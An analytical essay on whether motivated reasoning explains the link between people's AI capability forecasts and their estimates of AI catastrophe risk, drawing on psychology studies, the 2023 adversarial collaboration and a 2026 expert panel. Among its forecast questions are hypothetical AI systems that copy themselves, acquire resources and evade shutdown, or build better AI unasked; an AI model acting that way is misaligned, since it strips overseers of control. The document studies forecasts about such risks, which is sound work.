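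A healthy student has some reason to double-check a surprising medical result, whatever they were hoping for. Kunda tried to address this objection in a 1987 study in which men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Heavy consumption made no such difference among men, who presumably had similar beliefs about caffeine but weren't at risk. It also made no difference among women when the article described the health risks as mild.

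B. R. Sherman and Kunda later had people read an article saying that caffeine either sped up or slowed down a serious disease. Heavy caffeine consumers were harder to persuade that it sped the disease up, and light consumers were harder to persuade that it slowed the disease down. Both groups could still tell the stronger parts of the study's method from the weaker ones, but people who disliked the result rated all of the parts somewhat lower. If Tom is like them, he'll agree that a new AI system's success on a difficult test is impressive, but give it less weight than he would have given a failure on the same test.

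Biased evaluation of information is the best-supported step in the process. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) call it the clearest case of motivated reasoning in their review of the field, *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*. The evidence for biased memory is weaker. People remember welcome facts better on average, but the effect is small and varies a lot between studies, perhaps because people also need to remember unwelcome facts to argue against them.

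It is still hard to separate what people want from what they already believed. Celniker and Ditto tried in 2024 by asking participants whether a policy works and whether they support it. The participants then judged the quality of a made-up study, some without knowing its results. Hutmacher and colleagues report that both beliefs and wishes contributed to the bias. But measuring beliefs and wishes separately doesn't show whether one came from the other.

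By the end, Tom's capability forecast has fallen from 50% to 10%, which lowers his overall risk estimate proportionally, from 5% to 1%. His numbers are as coherent as Marta's. He hasn't changed his mind about how dangerous AGI would be, so his conditional risk estimate shows no trace of the motive. If many people did what Tom did, low capability forecasts would go with low risk estimates across the population for the same arithmetical reason as among honest forecasters. Some motivated people would probably lower their conditional risk estimates too, to be surer of a low overall risk, and only they would add the extra link between capability forecasts and conditional risk.

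### Why capability is a convenient thing to doubt

Tom could have kept his 50% probability of AGI and decided that AGI would be safe. One reason not to is the extra work. He would need a view on whether AI systems will have goals of their own, whether people could switch them off and whether companies would take precautions. He can skip these questions if he decides that AGI isn't coming.

Doubts about capability are also easy to support. Hutmacher and colleagues report that motivated reasoning seems to be most common when evidence is ambiguous, and evidence about AI often is. The same system may do well on an exam but fail at something simple. Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, accuses others of ignoring what AI can do, but mentions that chatbots tend to make up a quotation when he asks them to find one he half remembers. Someone who wants an example of AI being either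 stupid or brilliant can find one in a few minutes.

Tom doesn't have to invent his objections, either. In an experiment on capital punishment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, a single study swayed participants toward its conclusion whatever they had thought before, but they became more selective after the researchers gave them a list of criticisms. Arguments against AI's abilities are similarly easy to find, including slogans such as "stochastic parrot", which means that a language model only strings words together by probability. Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, a group of professors and students at Boston University, borrow Dan Williams's phrase "a marketplace of rationalizations" to describe how writers supply arguments that their readers already want and get attention and influence in return.

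Tom can also fool himself more easily because being wrong about 2050 does him almost no harm now. People are less likely to fool themselves when they would soon find out they were wrong, such as about whether they are good at a sport. A programmer who underestimates current AI could suffer for it much sooner, so wishful thinking should influence beliefs about today's tools less than it influences forecasts of AGI.

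Some people, though, have a motive to doubt AI's abilities whether or not AI is dangerous, because they dislike the capability itself. A translator, for example, may never have thought about extinction but hate the idea that a machine can do their job. If someone then asks them about catastrophe, their low risk estimate follows coherently from their low capability forecast. In this case motivated reasoning explains the capability forecast, and coherence explains its link to the risk estimate.

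Motivated reasoning can also work against the correlation. An executive at an AI company who wants to avoid worrying about AI risk can't easily decide that AI will stay weak, because the company's value depends on AI progress. It would be easier to trust the company's safety testing. The executive would then have a high capability forecast and a low risk estimate, so motivated reasoning predicts the usual correlation only among people who are free to doubt that AI will become highly capable.

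### Liking and disliking a technology

Feelings can affect risk estimates without any search for a weak premise. In *A Psychological Study of the Inverse Relationship Between Perceived Risk and Perceived Benefit* (1994), Alhakami and Slovic found that the more beneficial people think a technology is, the less risky they tend to think it is. There is no such general rule in reality, and if anything people might be expected to tolerate a high risk only where the benefit is also high. Alhakami and Slovic traced the pattern to people's overall opinion of a technology, with those who like it rating its benefits high and its risks low.

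Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues tested this in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). The affect heuristic is a shortcut in which people consult their feelings about a thing instead of working out its effects. In the first experiment, some participants rated risks and benefits under time pressure, which left them less time for analysis, and the inverse relationship between the two ratings became stronger. In the second, participants read about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. Information about benefits alone changed how risky they thought the technology was, and information about risks alone changed how beneficial they thought it was. Efendić and colleagues repeated the second experiment with a much larger sample in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022) and largely confirmed the result, although telling people that the benefits were low didn't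 raise their estimates of the risk.

The affect heuristic, which people sometimes use to explain why AI skeptics aren't worried, predicts the wrong combination of beliefs. Someone who likes AI should think it is useful and safe, and someone who dislikes it should think it is useless and dangerous, so the heuristic doesn't explain why a person would think AI is both useless and harmless. Capability is different from benefit, since a very capable AI could do enormous harm. But people who say that AI can't do anything properly are usually denying both its power and its usefulness, and the affect heuristic on its own would make them rate the risk higher.

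The heuristic fits some other groups better. Kumar and colleagues describe intellectuals and artists who say that language models are unreliable, bad for the environment and built on stolen work. These critics see low benefit and high risk, as the heuristic predicts. In Noema's *The Five Stages Of AI Grief*, Benjamin Bratton mentions critics who say both that AI isn't real and that it must be stopped at all costs. The heuristic only partly fits the superforecasters in the first section, who were more optimistic about AI than the public but also more likely to expect a deadly accident.

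Dislike of AI could still lead indirectly to a low estimate of extinction risk. Suppose a novelist dislikes AI and concludes that it is worthless. The novelist may then say that AI couldn't wipe out humanity because it is only a glorified autocomplete. The dislike lowers the capability forecast, and coherence with that forecast lowers the estimate of extinction risk. The same novelist might still rate AI's risk to the climate or to literature very high.

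### Diagnoses of "AI denial"

Several writers have claimed that people doubt AI for reasons like these. In VentureBeat's *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk*, the computer scientist Louis Rosenberg says society is in denial, the first stage of grief, because humans may soon lose their place as the most intelligent beings on the planet. He sees talk of an AI bubble and "AI slop" as a defense mechanism. Mounk describes three types of denial as "little more than cope": that AI is incompetent, that it is only a stochastic parrot, and that its economic effects will be small.

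The historian Rutger Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, compares left-wing skepticism about AI to right-wing denial of climate change. He says skeptics first claimed that AI only imitates, then that it would never reason, then that no serious business used it, and then that it was a financial bubble. A person who gives up each objection in turn but keeps the same conclusion seems to have wanted that conclusion all along. But Bregman doesn't follow any one person through all these objections. If different people raised them at different times, each may have been honestly mistaken once.

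Kumar and colleagues come closest to describing a mechanism. They think AI threatens the income of writers, artists and academics, and also their status, because it makes the knowledge that set them apart easy to get. Criticizing AI then becomes a way to show solidarity, and people whose jobs are safe join in. They quote the psychologist Paul Bloom, who compares asking academics about ChatGPT to asking taxi drivers about Uber. They also accept that these critics have real expertise about the institutions AI may be damaging, and that showing someone has a motive doesn't refute their argument.

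All of these diagnoses rest on anecdotes, analogies or general impressions, and none of the writers measured anyone's motives. Rosenberg offers the explanation as a personal belief. The accompanying figures, such as a Deloitte survey in which 85% of organizations had increased their AI investment in 2025, are about AI's success, as is Bregman's long list of achievements and revenue figures. If AI is improving as quickly as they say, the people who expected it to stall were wrong, but their error may have had causes other than motivated reasoning. People in AI safety make the same diagnosis, mostly from conversations with friends and strangers or Reddit comments. First-person accounts, such as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's description of his own resistance to the idea of AI risk, are slightly better evidence, but they are rare.

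Some of the same writers also mention a simpler explanation, which is that skeptics could underestimate AI because they haven't seen what it can do now. Bregman suspects that many of them tried ChatGPT in 2023, watched it fail at something and never went back. Kumar and colleagues say that many critics know only models that are several years out of date. Some of these people may be avoiding AI because they don't want to know what it can do, but others are just busy.

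Richard Stevens, a lawyer and fellow of the Discovery Institute, rejects the diagnosis. His Mind Matters article, *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, replies to one that Rosenberg wrote for Big Think. Stevens complains that Rosenberg's article doesn't name a single denialist. He also says it confuses denialism, the rejection of well-established facts, with denial, an ordinary reaction to something frightening, and that evidence of one isn't evidence of the other. In his view, calling critics denialists prejudices readers against them before those readers have heard the arguments.

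Stevens is right about the missing names, and right that disagreement alone doesn't show that either side has a psychological problem. His second point is less damaging, because people could reject established facts out of fear, though anyone who claims that they do needs evidence of both the rejection and the fear. The diagnosis also tends to conflate doubts about today's systems, which anyone can now test, with doubts about AGI, which are harder to check. A person can be impressed by current AI and still expect AGI to take decades.

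### The same charge against people who are worried

Kunda's account applies equally to people who want AI to be powerful or dangerous. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this charge in *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019). She describes an organization that said AGI would probably arrive within 20 years and that many of its reasons had to stay secret because publishing them would help people build AGI sooner. A colleague called this a very good lie because nobody could disprove it.

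Taylor argues that forecasting early dates brings in money, because optimistic projects attract more funding than cautious ones and the fear of falling behind a rival also attracts funding. One of her examples is Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government program of the 1980s to build intelligent computers. It led other countries to spend more on AI, then fell far short of its goals. She doesn't think that everyone involved is lying, and she says her evidence is suggestive rather than proof, which makes it similar to Rosenberg's and Bregman's.

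Besides money and the thrill of an apocalypse, the wish to belong can influence forecasts. Someone whose friends all expect AGI by 2030 may dislike telling them that it will take until 2070. If those friends also think AGI would be very dangerous, the same wish favors a high estimate of the risk.

Kumar and colleagues accuse company leaders of motivated reasoning, treating their predictions of superhuman AI as hype that the leaders have come to believe. This motive gives leaders a reason to predict early dates, but not clearly a reason to estimate a high risk. Some critics say that executives warn about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. But such warnings might equally frighten off customers and bring in regulators, so it isn't obvious whether high or low risk estimates serve a company's interests.

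Motivated worry also requires changing more beliefs than motivated dismissal. Tom removed most of his estimated risk by lowering one number, but raising the chance of AGI from 50% to 100% only doubles the overall risk. To go from a risk of 0.5% to one of 20%, someone who started with a 50% chance of AGI would also have to persuade themselves that AGI is at least 20 times as dangerous as they first thought.

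## What people answer when told to suppose that AGI arrives

A researcher can test whether doubts about capability keep someone's risk estimate low by asking a question such as "Suppose AGI arrives by 2035. How likely is it that AI then causes a catastrophe?" The answer is the person's conditional risk, P(C|A), which they can give even if they think AGI is very unlikely.

Marta, the careful forecaster from the first section, puts the overall risk at 1% because she gives AGI only a 10% chance of arriving. If she supposes it arrives, her estimate rises to 10%. Someone who is certain that AGI is coming and otherwise agrees with her would also say 10%.

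Sam also gives AGI a 10% chance, but he thinks it would have only a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. His overall estimate is 0.05%, and convincing him that AGI is certain would raise it only to 0.5%. Something besides doubt about capability must be keeping his estimate low. He may have an argument for safety that holds however capable AI becomes, or a belief that lowers both of his numbers, such as that the world changes slowly. Or he may dislike the idea of danger so much that he doubts both that AGI will arrive and that it would be dangerous.

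Tom's motivated reasoning is harder to detect because his fear lowered only his capability forecast. He would answer 10%, the same as Marta. A large rise in someone's risk estimate therefore shows that their low estimate depends on their capability forecast, but not how they arrived at that forecast, so it can't rule out motivated reasoning. The question is still useful for finding people like Sam, whose low estimates need a second explanation.

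Researchers can also ask people who worry about AI to suppose that AGI won't arrive this century. If their worry is about AGI, their risk estimate should fall almost to zero. If it stays at 20%, they are either worried about weaker AI or attached to the conclusion that AI is dangerous.

### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the most thorough attempt to ask people such questions. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, and it ran in April and May 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts, all of whom had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in a forecasting tournament the year before. The concerned participants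 were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, had recommended many of them.

For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued on a forum and held video calls that each paired a skeptic with a concerned participant. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Their main task was to find "cruxes", questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers they expected to change their risk estimates the most. They were estimating the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below a million or the world's yearly output stayed below $1 trillion.

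The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' fell from 25% to 20%. Since the organizers chose people for their disagreement, these figures don't show how common either view is. But the concerned group's final median was still about 170 times the skeptics', and that gap needs explaining.

Doubt that AGI will arrive, at least on one definition of AGI, explains almost none of the gap between the two groups' risk estimates. The participants also estimated the chance of "powerful AI" by 2100, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median was 90% among skeptics and 88% among the concerned. Assuming that only powerful AI could cause a catastrophe, dividing each group's final risk estimate by its capability forecast gives a conditional risk of about 0.13% for the skeptics and 23% for the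 concerned. Supposing that powerful AI arrives would hardly change the skeptics' risk estimate, because they already expected it to arrive.

Most of these skeptics were therefore more like Sam than Marta. They explained their low estimates by saying that extinction would require many things to go wrong in a short time, that people would respond to early signs of danger, and that nobody had shown that AIs were likely to develop goals that led them to kill everyone. Many also said that killing every last person is very difficult. The researchers partly tested this last reason by asking about a lesser disaster, in which AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years. The skeptics' median was then 1% and the concerned group's was 32%. The concerned group's estimate was still 32 times as high, but the ratio for extinction was 170, so the difficulty of killing the last survivors seems to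 explain part of the original gap.

Ignorance of the other side's arguments probably explains little of the disagreement. When participants listed the best arguments for each side, the skeptics and the concerned group each gave an account of the other's position that mostly matched what the other group wrote. This doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, since a person can understand an argument and still not want its conclusion to be true. Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated reasoning as one possible influence but didn't test for it.

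A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study thought the concerned group had more reason to be biased. If they are right, they may be among the most important people in history, while superforecasters would lose little by raising their risk estimate from 0.1% to 2% or 3%. That seems plausible, though a superforecaster might also hate to look gullible. Another commenter suggested checking whether the concerned group also trust long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If they trust such arguments only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. A similar check would work for skeptics who distrust such arguments.

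### Supposing explosive growth

The participants also estimated how likely various events were and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if each one happened. From each person's answers, the researchers calculated the implied risk of catastrophe if the event didn't happen. Here are the medians for five of the events, with the skeptics' figure first in each pair.

| Event | Chance that it happens | Risk by 2100 if it happens | Risk by 2100 if it doesn't |
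|---|---|---|---|
| World output grows more than 15% in a year, by 2070 | 2% / 43% | 0.5% / 26% | 0.10% / 19.75% |
| Safety testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown, by 2030 | 1% / 25% | 1.0% / 25% | 0.10% / 22.78% |
| An AI writes and deploys better AI-writing software without being asked, by 2030 | 2% / 10% | 0.21% / 30% | 0.10% / 20.71% |
| AI can reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code, by 2030 | 70% / 65% | 0.12% / 25% | 0.12% / 16% |
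| AI causes two disasters, the second much larger, by 2030 | 0.25% / 5% | 1.3% / 17% | 0.10% / 23.38% |

The growth question comes closest to asking about AGI, because it is hard to see what else could make the world economy grow that fast. The highest chance any skeptic gave such growth was 11.2%, below the concerned group's lowest forecast of 15%. Across all 22 people, the correlation between this forecast and the risk estimate was 0.72. This strong correlation fits the usual pattern, though choosing people from the two extremes of opinion about risk probably made it stronger.

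Yet the growth forecasts explain little of the gap in risk estimates. If the median skeptic accepted the concerned group's 43% chance of explosive growth and changed nothing else, their overall risk estimate would be 43% of 0.5% plus 57% of 0.10%, or about 0.27%. Even certainty of explosive growth would raise it only to 0.5%. A concerned participant who accepted the skeptics' 2% chance of explosive growth would still have a risk estimate of 19.9%.

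These calculations are approximate because combining a group's medians doesn't always give the median of its members' overall risk estimates. For example, three people might give AGI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and put the chance of catastrophe if it does at 90%, 50% and 10%, respectively. Multiplying the two medians gives 25%, but multiplying each person's own estimates gives 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%. In this study the error seems to be small. Combining the skeptics' medians for growth gives an overall risk of 0.11%, close to the 0.10% they started with, and combining the concerned group's gives 22.4%, compared with 25%. Rosenberg and colleagues published their data, so anyone could repeat the calculation for each participant.

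Both groups' final answers were also coherent. The researchers asked people to revise any set of answers that broke the rules of probability, and dropped 13 of the 647 sets, some of which were implausible rather than incoherent. Coherence alone therefore can't explain why the two groups' answers were so far apart.

Individual answers varied more than the medians suggest. One skeptic, whom the report calls Kim, put the risk at 0.02% but would raise it to 5% if testers found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Kim gave that finding a 0.1% chance. Another skeptic, Gus, would go from 0.5% to 5% on the same finding. Both would then be slightly more worried than the least worried concerned participant, who started at 4%. Kim and Gus answered much as Marta would, because their low estimates depended partly on doubting that AI would have such abilities. But the median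 skeptic would raise their estimate of the risk by 2100 to only 1.3%, even if AI caused two deadly disasters by 2030.

Explosive growth is also an imperfect stand-in for AGI, because participants disagreed about how it would affect the risk. Ten thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four thought it would make no difference. This may be partly because the definition excluded anything made by AI outside human control, so explosive growth could happen only if people had kept control of some very productive AI.

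Two concerned participants held opposite views of what explosive growth would mean for risk, a disagreement that the group's median doesn't show. Vincent gave explosive growth a 35% chance and put the risk at 60% if it happened and 13.9% if it didn't, because AI that could transform the economy would probably be powerful enough to kill everyone. Stella gave it a 52% chance and put the risk at 1% if it happened and 19.8% if it didn't. Stella took the growth to mean that people had learned to control very capable AI, and thought they might then use it to control later systems.

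### Disagreement about stronger AI

The near-perfect agreement about powerful AI doesn't show that the groups expected equally capable AI. When asked for the year by which AI would have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median skeptic said 2450. Three skeptics said it would never happen. Humans counted as displaced once AI's power over people at least matched the power people had over other species in 2023.

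The skeptics explained the long delay by suggesting that AI might do 95% of mental work and still need people for the rest, as self-driving cars have needed human help with unusual situations. They also thought robots might improve much more slowly than software. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, because of its cost or a collective decision, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

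If A means AI that has displaced humans, disagreement about capability could explain most of the gap after all. A skeptic might give this a 1% chance of happening by 2100 and a 12% chance of leading to an existential catastrophe if it did. Their overall risk estimate would be 0.12%, the same as the median skeptic's. A concerned person might put the two probabilities at 80% and 25%, which gives an overall risk of 20%. Their estimates would differ by a factor of 80 on whether such AI will exist, but only by a factor of about two on how dangerous it would be. The participants didn't estimate the risk if AI displaced humans, so we can't tell from the study whether their views looked like this.

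The displacement question has its own problem because it is about power as well as capability. If AI has as much power over people as people have over other animals, human control has already failed or people have given it up. Someone who expects companies and governments to keep control of very capable AI will therefore give a late date. Asking them to suppose that AI displaces humans removes their doubts about capability, but also their main reason for expecting safety.

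The skeptics were more worried about the distant future. The researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including AI cutting the population by half or making life miserable in most countries. The median skeptic gave these a 7.6% chance of happening before 2100, 12% in the following century and 20% between 2200 and 3023, while the concerned group's medians were 35%, 3% and 1%. Over the whole thousand years, the median skeptic put the risk at about 30% and the median concerned participant at 40%. People who couldn't bear to think of AI as dangerous would probably not have said 30%. But a disaster in 2500 is much less frightening than one in 2050, so someone who wanted to feel safe could predict a distant disaster rather than deny the danger. Several skeptics found even their own estimates for this century worrying, and one said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

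The results were slightly different in the tournament that preceded this study. When superforecasters there supposed that AGI would arrive, their median forecast of AI-caused extinction by 2100 more than quadrupled from 0.38%, which would put it above 1.5%. The AI experts' median was 3% without that supposition. Doubts about capability seem to explain a good part of the difference between this larger group of superforecasters and the experts, but not all of it.

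### Slow and rapid progress in the 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has since put a similar question to LEAP, the much larger panel from the first section. LEAP's 339 experts come from industry, academia and elsewhere and make new forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In the ninth wave, between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the institute asked them to estimate the risk of catastrophe in two possible worlds. In the slow world, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid world, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. As in the first section, a catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and here AI has to be the direct cause. These are the median expert's answers.

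| AI causes a catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The typical expert's risk estimate therefore depends heavily on AI capability. Suppose someone shares both medians for 2100 and thinks that one of these two worlds will come about. If they give the rapid world a 10% chance, their overall risk estimate is 2.8%. If they raise that chance to 90%, their estimate becomes 9.2%. Coherent beliefs would produce this kind of link between capability forecasts and risk estimates even without motivated reasoning.

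However, changing those scenario probabilities could not move this person's risk estimate below 2% or above 10%. Anyone who puts the risk of the same catastrophe at 0.1% or 40% must therefore disagree with the median expert about how dangerous at least one of the scenarios would be.

The median skeptic of 2023 also raised their estimate fivefold when they supposed explosive growth, but they started much lower. Their estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.5%, while the panel's rose from 2% to 10%. The suppositions, the people and the definitions of catastrophe were all different, so the match in proportion may be a coincidence. Still, the skeptics' increase is evidence against the idea that they wouldn't let any news about capability affect their view of the danger.

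AGI could still arrive after 2030 in the slow world, because the scenario covers only the years up to then. In the previous wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI that could outperform 90% of professionals at nearly all the work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that by 2100 most of the panel would agree such AI existed, and the median forecast for the year was 2050. Much of the 2% risk in the slow world may therefore come from AGI that arrives later. The two columns compare early AGI with a mixture of late AGI and no AGI, so they probably understate how much danger these experts think AGI adds.

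The wording of the scenarios has also drawn criticism. In the slow scenario, as the institute first described it in 2025, AI could already do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expected AI to stall had no lower option and had to choose the closest match. A researcher who co-wrote the panel's report replied that respondents understood this, and that some thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. But estimates of the risk in a scenario are hard to compare if people disagree about whether it has already happened.

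A second criticism was that *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, presented the scenario forecasts as probabilities. The experts had predicted what share of the panel would pick each scenario at the end of 2030, but the post originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. The institute later changed this description. Someone who is 60% sure of superhuman AI by 2030, and thinks every panelist would then pick "rapid", might answer 60% or 100% depending on how they understand the task. Multiplying the 23% by the catastrophe estimates therefore doesn't give the panel's overall risk.

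The published medians for the two worlds may also come from different people. A better test would compare each expert's own forecast of progress with both of their risk estimates. The institute did something similar for another question when it calculated each respondent's ratio of AI risk to the total risk of global catastrophe this century. The median expert attributed about 67% of the total to AI in the rapid world and about 30% in the slow one.

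### How the question can mislead

Two honest people can interpret "suppose AGI arrives by 2035" differently. One imagines the world as they now believe it to be, with AGI added. The other considers what they would believe if they learned that AGI had arrived, including what else they must have been wrong about. The first reading is usually called causal and the second evidential. The conditional probability in the formula for overall risk uses the evidential reading.

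The difference can be large for someone whose low capability forecast and low risk estimate have a common cause. Suppose Sam's sister Nora is 90% sure that intelligence confers little power. If she is right, she gives AGI a 3% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. If she is wrong, she gives it a 30% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. On the causal reading, she stays 90% confident in her belief, so her answer is 90% of 1% plus 10% of 10%, or 1.9%. On the evidential reading, AGI's arrival by 2035 is evidence against her belief and lowers her confidence to about 47%. Her answer is then about 5.7%, three times as high.

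Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their questions allowed both readings, and think most participants chose the evidential one. In their example, a forecaster would worry more about AI if the United States passed strict AI laws. The forecaster might think that the laws would help but that only alarming events would get them passed.

The evidential reading makes some of the skeptics' answers harder to understand. As a group, they relied on the idea that the world usually changes slowly, and a year of 15% growth would be a dramatic counterexample. Yet four of the eleven said it wouldn't change their risk estimate at all. One, Flint, wrote, "Really tough for me to see the linkage here," and explained that extinction would come from major misalignment, not from growth. If slow change was these four skeptics' main reason, their estimates should have gone up, but perhaps they relied more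 on other arguments, such as the difficulty of killing everyone.

Doubters may also imagine a weaker AGI. Someone who finds AGI far-fetched will probably picture a system that only just meets the definition, while someone who expects it soon may picture one that keeps improving until it far surpasses humans. A skeptic called Ash said of the question about AI that copies itself and evades shutdown, "I can imagine these conditions being met but in an underwhelming way." Ash and a worried expert might agree completely about how dangerous any particular system would be and still give very different answers, because they are picturing different systems. So a low answer can still reflect doubt about capability, which the question was supposed to remove.

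Supposing that AGI arrives by 2035 also means supposing that progress is fast. Both optimistic and pessimistic LEAP forecasters agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. The panel's medians allow a rough estimate of the difference, assuming that only AGI can cause a catastrophe and that AGI still has a 70% chance of arriving by 2100 in the slow world. The 2% risk in that world then implies a risk of about 2.9% if AGI arrives late, compared with 10% in the rapid world. Part of this difference arises because early AGI would have more decades before 2100 in which to cause a catastrophe. A person who expects AGI in 2080 might reasonably put the risk at 3% if told to suppose that AGI arrives this century, and at 10% if told to suppose that it arrives by 2035.

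Some people won't suppose that AGI arrives. If a person gives AGI a probability of exactly zero, any probability conditional on AGI is undefined, because the formula divides by zero. Narayanan and Kapoor object that superintelligence may make no sense as a concept, and people who consider it meaningless can't estimate its consequences either. In a survey, such people might skip the question or repeat their overall risk estimate. A researcher who sees only the number could mistake a low repeated estimate for confidence that AGI would be safe. People might refuse because they want to avoid an unwelcome thought, but they could equally have a fair complaint that the question is vague.

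People who do try may not have stable answers. The concerned group considered two possible AI disasters twice, first for about ten minutes and later for about an hour. Their median estimate of existential catastrophe if the disasters happened was 37% the first time and 17% the second, though the samples differed slightly and parts of the question had been clarified. The second time, one participant said 90% and another 6%. How people are asked to answer also matters. In a survey on human extinction by 2100, the median was 5% when people answered with a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the odds of unlikely events such as a lightning strike.

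The order of the questions can by itself produce a low estimate of the risk if AGI arrives. The participants in 2023 gave their overall risk estimates first, and the researchers later asked them to correct any conditional forecasts that didn't fit. Someone who has already said 0.1% overall and thinks AGI is 90% likely can't coherently put the risk if AGI arrives above about 0.11%. If they chose the 0.1% on instinct, or because a higher number felt alarming, and then worked backward, their conditional estimate wouldn't be a separate judgment about how dangerous AGI is.

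### A better question

A survey could avoid many of these problems by asking about conditional risk first and describing the supposed AI in detail. It could borrow the panel's definition of AGI and ask something like this:

> Suppose that by the end of 2035 companies can buy an AI system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at nearly all the work in every desk-based occupation, for at most five times the cost of a human worker. Assume that it really is this capable, even if you think that is very unlikely. Take into account anything else its arrival would tell you about the world. What is the probability that, in the 20 years after it arrives, AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period?

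Because the period is fixed at 20 years, early AGI doesn't get extra decades to cause harm. The second sentence makes it harder to imagine a system that barely qualifies, and the third is worded to get the evidential reading. People who think the supposition makes no sense should be able to say so instead of giving a number. Others could give their answer as both a percentage and "1 in X", and correct it if the two didn't match.

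The same people should then answer again for an arrival date of 2060, to show how much their estimates depend on speed. They should also answer for a much stronger AI that outperforms the best human experts working together with ordinary AI tools. If Ash's answer rose sharply for the stronger system, that would mean doubts about capability had kept the first answer low. If it stayed at 0.1% in every version, the researcher could ask what Ash thinks would prevent a catastrophe, and whether that safeguard would still work if AI had progressed much faster than Ash expected.

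People would say how likely each kind of AI is, and give their overall risk estimate, only after this. Worried respondents would also estimate the risk if no AI of either kind arrived before 2100. If that estimate was still high, they would explain what would cause the catastrophe.

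## When unequal responses to evidence reveal a motive

Tom and Marta give the same answer when told to suppose that AGI arrives, but Tom gives less weight than Marta to signs that AI is improving. A researcher might be able to detect this difference by watching how they respond to welcome and unwelcome news.

### Bayes' rule and a biased version of it

Bayes' rule describes how a coherent person changes a belief when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, 80% means 4 to 1, and 10% means 1 to 9. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E:

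P(H|E) / P(not H|E) = [P(E|H) / P(E|not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)]

The left-hand side is the odds of H after the evidence, and the last fraction is the odds before it. The middle fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if H is true than if H is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of H, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

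Suppose AI companies give each new system a difficult test. A system has an 80% chance of passing if AGI will arrive by 2050 and a 20% chance if it won't. A pass is four times as likely if AGI will arrive by then, and a failure is four times as likely if it won't, so the two results are equally strong evidence in opposite directions. A Bayesian who starts out 50% confident that AGI will arrive by 2050 moves to 80% after a pass and back to 50% if the next system fails.

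A simple model of asymmetric updating, in which people move further on welcome evidence than on equally strong unwelcome evidence, raises the likelihood ratio to a power, w:

odds after = odds before × (likelihood ratio)^w

A Bayesian has a w of 1 for all evidence. Suppose Tom, who would have given AGI a 50% chance if it hadn't frightened him, has a w of 1 for failures but 0.5 for passes. A pass multiplies his odds by 2, the square root of 4, while a failure still divides them by 4.

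| Result | Bayesian | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| Pass | 80% | 67% |
| Failure | 50% | 33% |
| Pass | 80% | 50% |
| Failure | 50% | 20% |
| Pass | 80% | 33% |
| Failure | 50% | 11% |

Tom ends up close to the 10% he gives in surveys, although the evidence was perfectly balanced. His estimate moved in the right direction after every result, so he could sincerely claim that he changes his mind when the facts change. Someone who wanted AGI to arrive and gave half weight to failures instead would go from 50% to 89% on the same six results.

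A low w doesn't cause drift by itself. A person with a w of 0.5 for all evidence would go from 50% to 67% after a pass and back to 50% after a failure. Psychologists call this conservatism, and it makes people slow to learn without favoring either side.

Researchers also have to compare the factors by which people's odds change, because changes in percentage points can make an unbiased person look biased. A Bayesian who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% would raise that estimate by 0.3 points after evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, but lower it by less than 0.1 points after equally strong evidence in the other direction, with a ratio of 1/4. One who starts at 25% would raise the estimate by 32 points or lower it by 17. Both seem to respond more to alarming evidence only because they started below 50%.

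### How far a coherent person can expect to move

Before the evidence arrives, a coherent person's estimate has to equal the average of the estimates she might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each one is:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H|E) + P(not E) × P(H|not E)

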